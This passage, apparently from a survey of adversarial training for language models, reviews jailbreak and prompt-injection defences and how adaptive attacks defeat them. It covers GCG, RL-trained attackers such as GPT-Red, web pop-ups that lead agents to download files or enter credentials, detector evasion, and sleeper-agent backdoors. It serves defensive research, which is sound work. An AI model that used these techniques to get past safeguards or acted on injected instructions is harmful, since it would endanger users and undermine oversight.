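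In 2024, Mazeika and colleagues automated the search in a method called R2D2, which they published with the HarmBench test set. R2D2 keeps a pool of attack strings and improves some of them with GCG as the model changes. Let $x$ be a harmful request, $s$ its current attack string, $t$ the start of a harmful answer and $r$ a refusal. Leaving out the weights of the terms, training minimizes

$$-\log\big(1-p_\theta(t\mid x,s)\big)-\log p_\theta(r\mid x,s)+L_{\text{ordinary}},$$

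where $L_{\text{ordinary}}$ is the loss on normal conversations. The first term makes the harmful answer less likely, the second makes a refusal more likely, and the third keeps the model useful. R2D2 greatly reduced the success of GCG but gave much less protection against attacks in which another language model rewrites the request in ordinary language. This resembles the poor transfer between norms in image classifiers.

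### Perturbing embeddings and activations

Running GCG throughout training is expensive. Xhonneux and colleagues avoided the discrete search in 2024 by attacking the embeddings, the lists of numbers into which a model converts its tokens. If $e(x)$ is the embedding of a request, the attacker looks for

$$\delta^*=\arg\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\; \log p_\theta\big(t\mid e(x)+\delta\big).$$

Training then makes the refusal more likely and the harmful answer less likely at $e(x)+\delta^*$, while a separate loss preserves normal behaviour. The attack is an ordinary gradient search, so it needs far less computation than GCG.

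An altered embedding usually corresponds to no real text, and real attacks can change embeddings by far more than the training budget allows. Protection against text attacks therefore requires robustness to altered embeddings to transfer to real text. Xhonneux and colleagues found substantial improvements against three kinds of text attack in five models with 2 to 7 billion parameters.

Latent adversarial training applies the same idea deeper in the network. If $h_\theta$ is the part of the model before a chosen layer and $g_\theta$ the rest, the objective is

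$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} L\big(g_\theta(h_\theta(x)+\delta),\,y\big)\Big],$$

where $y$ is the desired answer. Casper and colleagues proposed it in 2024 for failures that developers do not foresee. Internal activations may represent ideas more directly than tokens do, so one change to them could stand in for many different prompts. Later that year, Sheshadri and colleagues directed the attack towards specific harmful answers and reported better jailbreak resistance than R2D2 with far less computation.

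These methods might also help remove planted backdoors, which make a model misbehave only when a secret trigger appears. Hubinger and colleagues found in 2024 that ordinary adversarial training failed to remove such backdoors and could teach the model to recognize its trigger more precisely. Sheshadri and colleagues reported more success with latent attacks, even when they did not know the trigger.

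### Larger models and stronger attackers

In work first published in 2024, Howe and colleagues studied how robustness changes with scale. They compared models of many sizes on classification tasks such as spam detection, which don't require a judge. Larger models were not consistently more robust without adversarial training. During adversarial training, they needed fewer attack examples to reach a given level of robustness, but used more computation because each example took more computation to process.

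Attack success rose smoothly as attackers used more computation, against both undefended and adversarially trained models. At every model size tested, attackers gained more from extra computation than defenders did. The trend across sizes suggested that defenders might eventually gain the advantage with much larger models, but applying this result to systems that write free text and use tools requires extrapolating from classifiers.

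### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

Many designers of language-model defences tested them on fixed lists of old attack prompts, or ran a general attack such as GCG without adapting it. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested twelve published defences more thoroughly. They used four families of attack:

- Gradient methods estimate which token changes will help.
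- Reinforcement learning trains a language model to write better attacks, using scores from the target.
- Search methods keep the most promising attacks and have a language model vary them.
- Human attackers took part in an online competition with more than 500 participants.

For each defence, they chose the attack that seemed most likely to work. The table gives the best automated results.

| Type of defence | Defence | Attack success rate |
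|---|---|---|
| Added instructions | Spotlighting | over 95% |
| Added instructions | Prompt Sandwiching | over 95% |
| Added instructions | RPO | 98% |
| Training | Circuit Breakers | 100% |
| Training | StruQ | every case tested |
| Training | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Separate detector | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | over 90% each |
| Separate detector | PIGuard | 71% |
| Hidden check | MELON | 95% |
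| Hidden check | Data Sentinel | over 80% accuracy on the attacker's task |

The rates come from different tasks and attacks, so they cannot be used to rank the defences. Against MELON, an attacker who knew how it works succeeded 95% of the time, and one without that knowledge succeeded 76% of the time. On a selected set of scenarios, the search attack succeeded in 69%, and the human participants together succeeded in all of them. That comparison favours the humans, because they succeeded in a scenario if any one of them found a working attack.

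The three trained defences failed even though they change the model itself, which should have made them the best candidates for lasting protection. Against MetaSecAlign, a fixed set of prompt injections succeeded 2% of the time, while the search attack succeeded 96% of the time. Nasr and colleagues attribute these failures to training on a fixed or weak set of attacks, the same mistake that made single-step training fail on images. They argue that the attack has to adapt during training.

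The explanation fits StruQ and MetaSecAlign better than Circuit Breakers, which disrupts the internal activations that accompany harmful answers. Its designers presented it as an alternative to adversarial training. R2D2, embedding attacks and latent adversarial training do adapt the attack during training, but none was among the twelve. The study therefore provides little direct evidence about whether those methods would withstand the same attacks.

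### Attack algorithms written by agents

MetaSecAlign was also a target of automated research. AutoAdvExBench had tested whether language models could break particular image defences, but *Claudini* (2026) used them to invent general attack algorithms. An agent running Claude Opus 4.6 received 33 existing methods with their results, then repeatedly wrote a new method and tested it with a fixed amount of computation.

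In one experiment, the agent developed its methods on three unrelated models. It had to force each model to output random tokens, so a method could not succeed by exploiting the meaning of the text. The best method then transferred to Meta-SecAlign-70B, a 70-billion-parameter version of the defended model. On 50 new instructions, it made the model print the attacker's chosen word every time, while the best earlier method, after automatic tuning, succeeded 82% of the time.

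That is a difference of nine instructions, and the older method had already defeated most of the defence. The attacker could also compute gradients through the model, which outsiders cannot do with a commercial system. The improvement was larger in a second experiment, against a model that OpenAI released for filtering unsafe messages. The success rate on 40 new test requests rose from 47.5% with the best earlier method to 75% and 80% in two runs.

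Most of the progress came from combining and tuning known techniques. Opus 4.6 reached a best training loss of 0.12 when it started with the whole collection, and 2.12 when it started with GCG alone. Agents may therefore be much better at improving established attacks than at finding new kinds. Even so, *Claudini* recommends such automated search as a minimum test for any new defence.

### Training the attacker as well

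Jointly training an attacker and a defender addresses the main criticism of the three trained defences, because the attacks keep changing. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) reports that, on one model, one such method reduced the success rate of an attack that rewrites requests in readable language from 45.0% to 7.2%. The success rate of GCG, whose strings often look like gibberish, fell less, from 61.6% to 25.3%. The training targeted readable attacks, so the protection was again strongest against the kind of attack the designers had in mind.

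OpenAI applied the idea on a much larger scale. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, started with GPT-5.5 and trained it to attack other models, using about as much computation as the reinforcement-learning stage of a recent GPT-5 model. Each round of training works as follows:

1. The program chooses a task, a defending model and one place where the attacker may write, such as a search result or a file.
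2. The attacker tries out drafts on the defender, sees what happens and submits a final version.
3. The program checks that the attack stays within the rules. An invalid attack earns nothing.
4. The defender does its task with the attack in place. The attacker earns a reward if the attack works, and the defender earns one for resisting it and completing the task.
5. The program updates both models.

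An attacker trained against a single defender often used a narrow range of attacks, which became more varied when it trained against many defenders. In smaller experiments, defenders trained against a learning attacker became more robust to new attacks than those trained against a fixed one.

OpenAI then included GPT-Red's attacks in the training of GPT-5.6. Wallace and colleagues report several results:

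- When GPT-Red attacked GPT-5.6 directly in scenarios from a 2025 prompt-injection contest, it succeeded less than 4% of the time. It could query GPT-5.6 while preparing its attacks, and no outside safeguards were active.
- On groups of attacks, datasets and a whole field of work left out of training, GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of attacks.
- It resisted all the attacks that people had written for the 2025 contest, after a manual check corrected one scoring error.

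The contest result is the weakest evidence, because people wrote those attacks for older models and did not adapt them to GPT-5.6. The figure below 4% comes from an adaptive attacker, but GPT-5.6 had been trained on that attacker's attacks. KataGo also beat the adversaries it had trained against, and then lost to a new one. A more informative test would train a new attacker against the finished GPT-5.6, or let outside experts attack it for a long time. The results on attacks left out of training suggest a much less complete defence, although scoring errors made some of those results look worse than they were.

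Outside tests show that robustness can also fall between releases. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) found that the jailbreak success rate fell from 5.76% for Opus 4.8 to 2.72% for Fable 5, then rose to 8.19% for a point release. The rate for single attempts at persuasion rose from 0.42% for Fable 5 to 7.63% for the point release. Fixed methods of disguising a request had a confirmed success rate of at most 0.2% in campaigns totalling 50,000 attempts. These rates reflect everything that went into each model, so they cannot isolate the effect of adversarial training, but they show that fixed attacks can make a model look more robust than it is.

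### Web agents

A web agent clicks, types and downloads files for its user, so a successful prompt injection can do immediate damage. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested agents on copies of ten websites with misleading pop-ups. An attack succeeded if the agent downloaded a file, typed into a fake sign-in page or granted a permission before the defence intervened. The adaptive attacker knew how each defence worked and had up to ten rounds to revise a page.

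Adaptive attacks succeeded about 92% of the time on average, both against agents that see only screenshots and against agents that also receive a list of the page's buttons and links. The original pages, without adaptation, succeeded 92.0% and 89.3% of the time respectively against undefended agents, and most defences hardly changed those rates. Averaged over all the defences, the original pages still succeeded about 78% and 81% of the time, so most of the adaptive attacks' success was not due to adaptation.

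Adaptation mattered most against the few defences that had seemed to work. One detector had reduced attack success to 24.3% for screenshot agents and 15.9% for the others, but the adaptive attacker raised these rates to 78.3% and 80.6%. These agents ran on a small model with 8 billion parameters. Pages that had fooled them also worked on agents running two other models, with 12 and 30 billion parameters, at average success rates of about 84% to 95%. None of the three models is a leading commercial system, and the rates may be lower for those systems.

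Zhang and colleagues also retrained a detector on their attack pages. The attacks' success rate against it fell to zero, but it raised false alarms on 38.9% of harmless pop-ups for screenshot agents and 76.7% for the other agents. The comparison figures for the original detector match its results on the fixed pages, so the zero was probably measured without an attacker who adapted to the retrained version. According to *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark that rewrites prompt injections to evade a given defence, such an attacker would run the same search again on the new detector.

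### Raising the attacker's cost

A defence may be useful even if a determined attacker can break it. Nasr and colleagues assumed a well-funded attacker and did not study the resources each attack required. Many real attackers have less time and money. A developer can also combine a trained model with filters, monitoring and limits on what the model may do. By this argument, the layers together only need to make an attack take more time and money than it is worth.

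Using several filters helps only if they miss different attacks, as with combinations of image detectors. Three filters that each miss 10% of attacks together let through 0.1% if their misses are independent, but 10% if they all miss the same attacks. Nasr and colleagues also got past combinations of filters. They conclude that stacking more filters does not solve the problem, though filters do stop some less skilled attackers.

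Monitoring can help by limiting the number of attempts. Suppose each attempt succeeds 4% of the time, independently of the others. After 25 attempts, an attacker has a 64% chance of at least one success. If the developer detects a fifth of the failed attempts and suspends the account at the first detection, the attacker's chance of ever succeeding with that account is only about 17%.

This protection is weaker if the attacker can open new accounts or practise elsewhere. GPT-Red practised on a simulation of a vending-machine business run by a language model, then attacked the real business and achieved all three of its goals, including cutting a price to $0.50. In a prompt injection, the attacker may not need an account, because the user's own agent opens the page containing the injection.

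Defences that limit the agent's actions do not depend on recognizing an attack. In *AutoDojo*'s tests, the most robust defences were CaMeL and ROPE, which restrict where the details of an action may come from. Under such a rule, an agent could refuse to send money to an account number it read on a web page, however convincing the page was. The rule also blocks some legitimate requests, such as paying an invoice whose account number appears only in an email.
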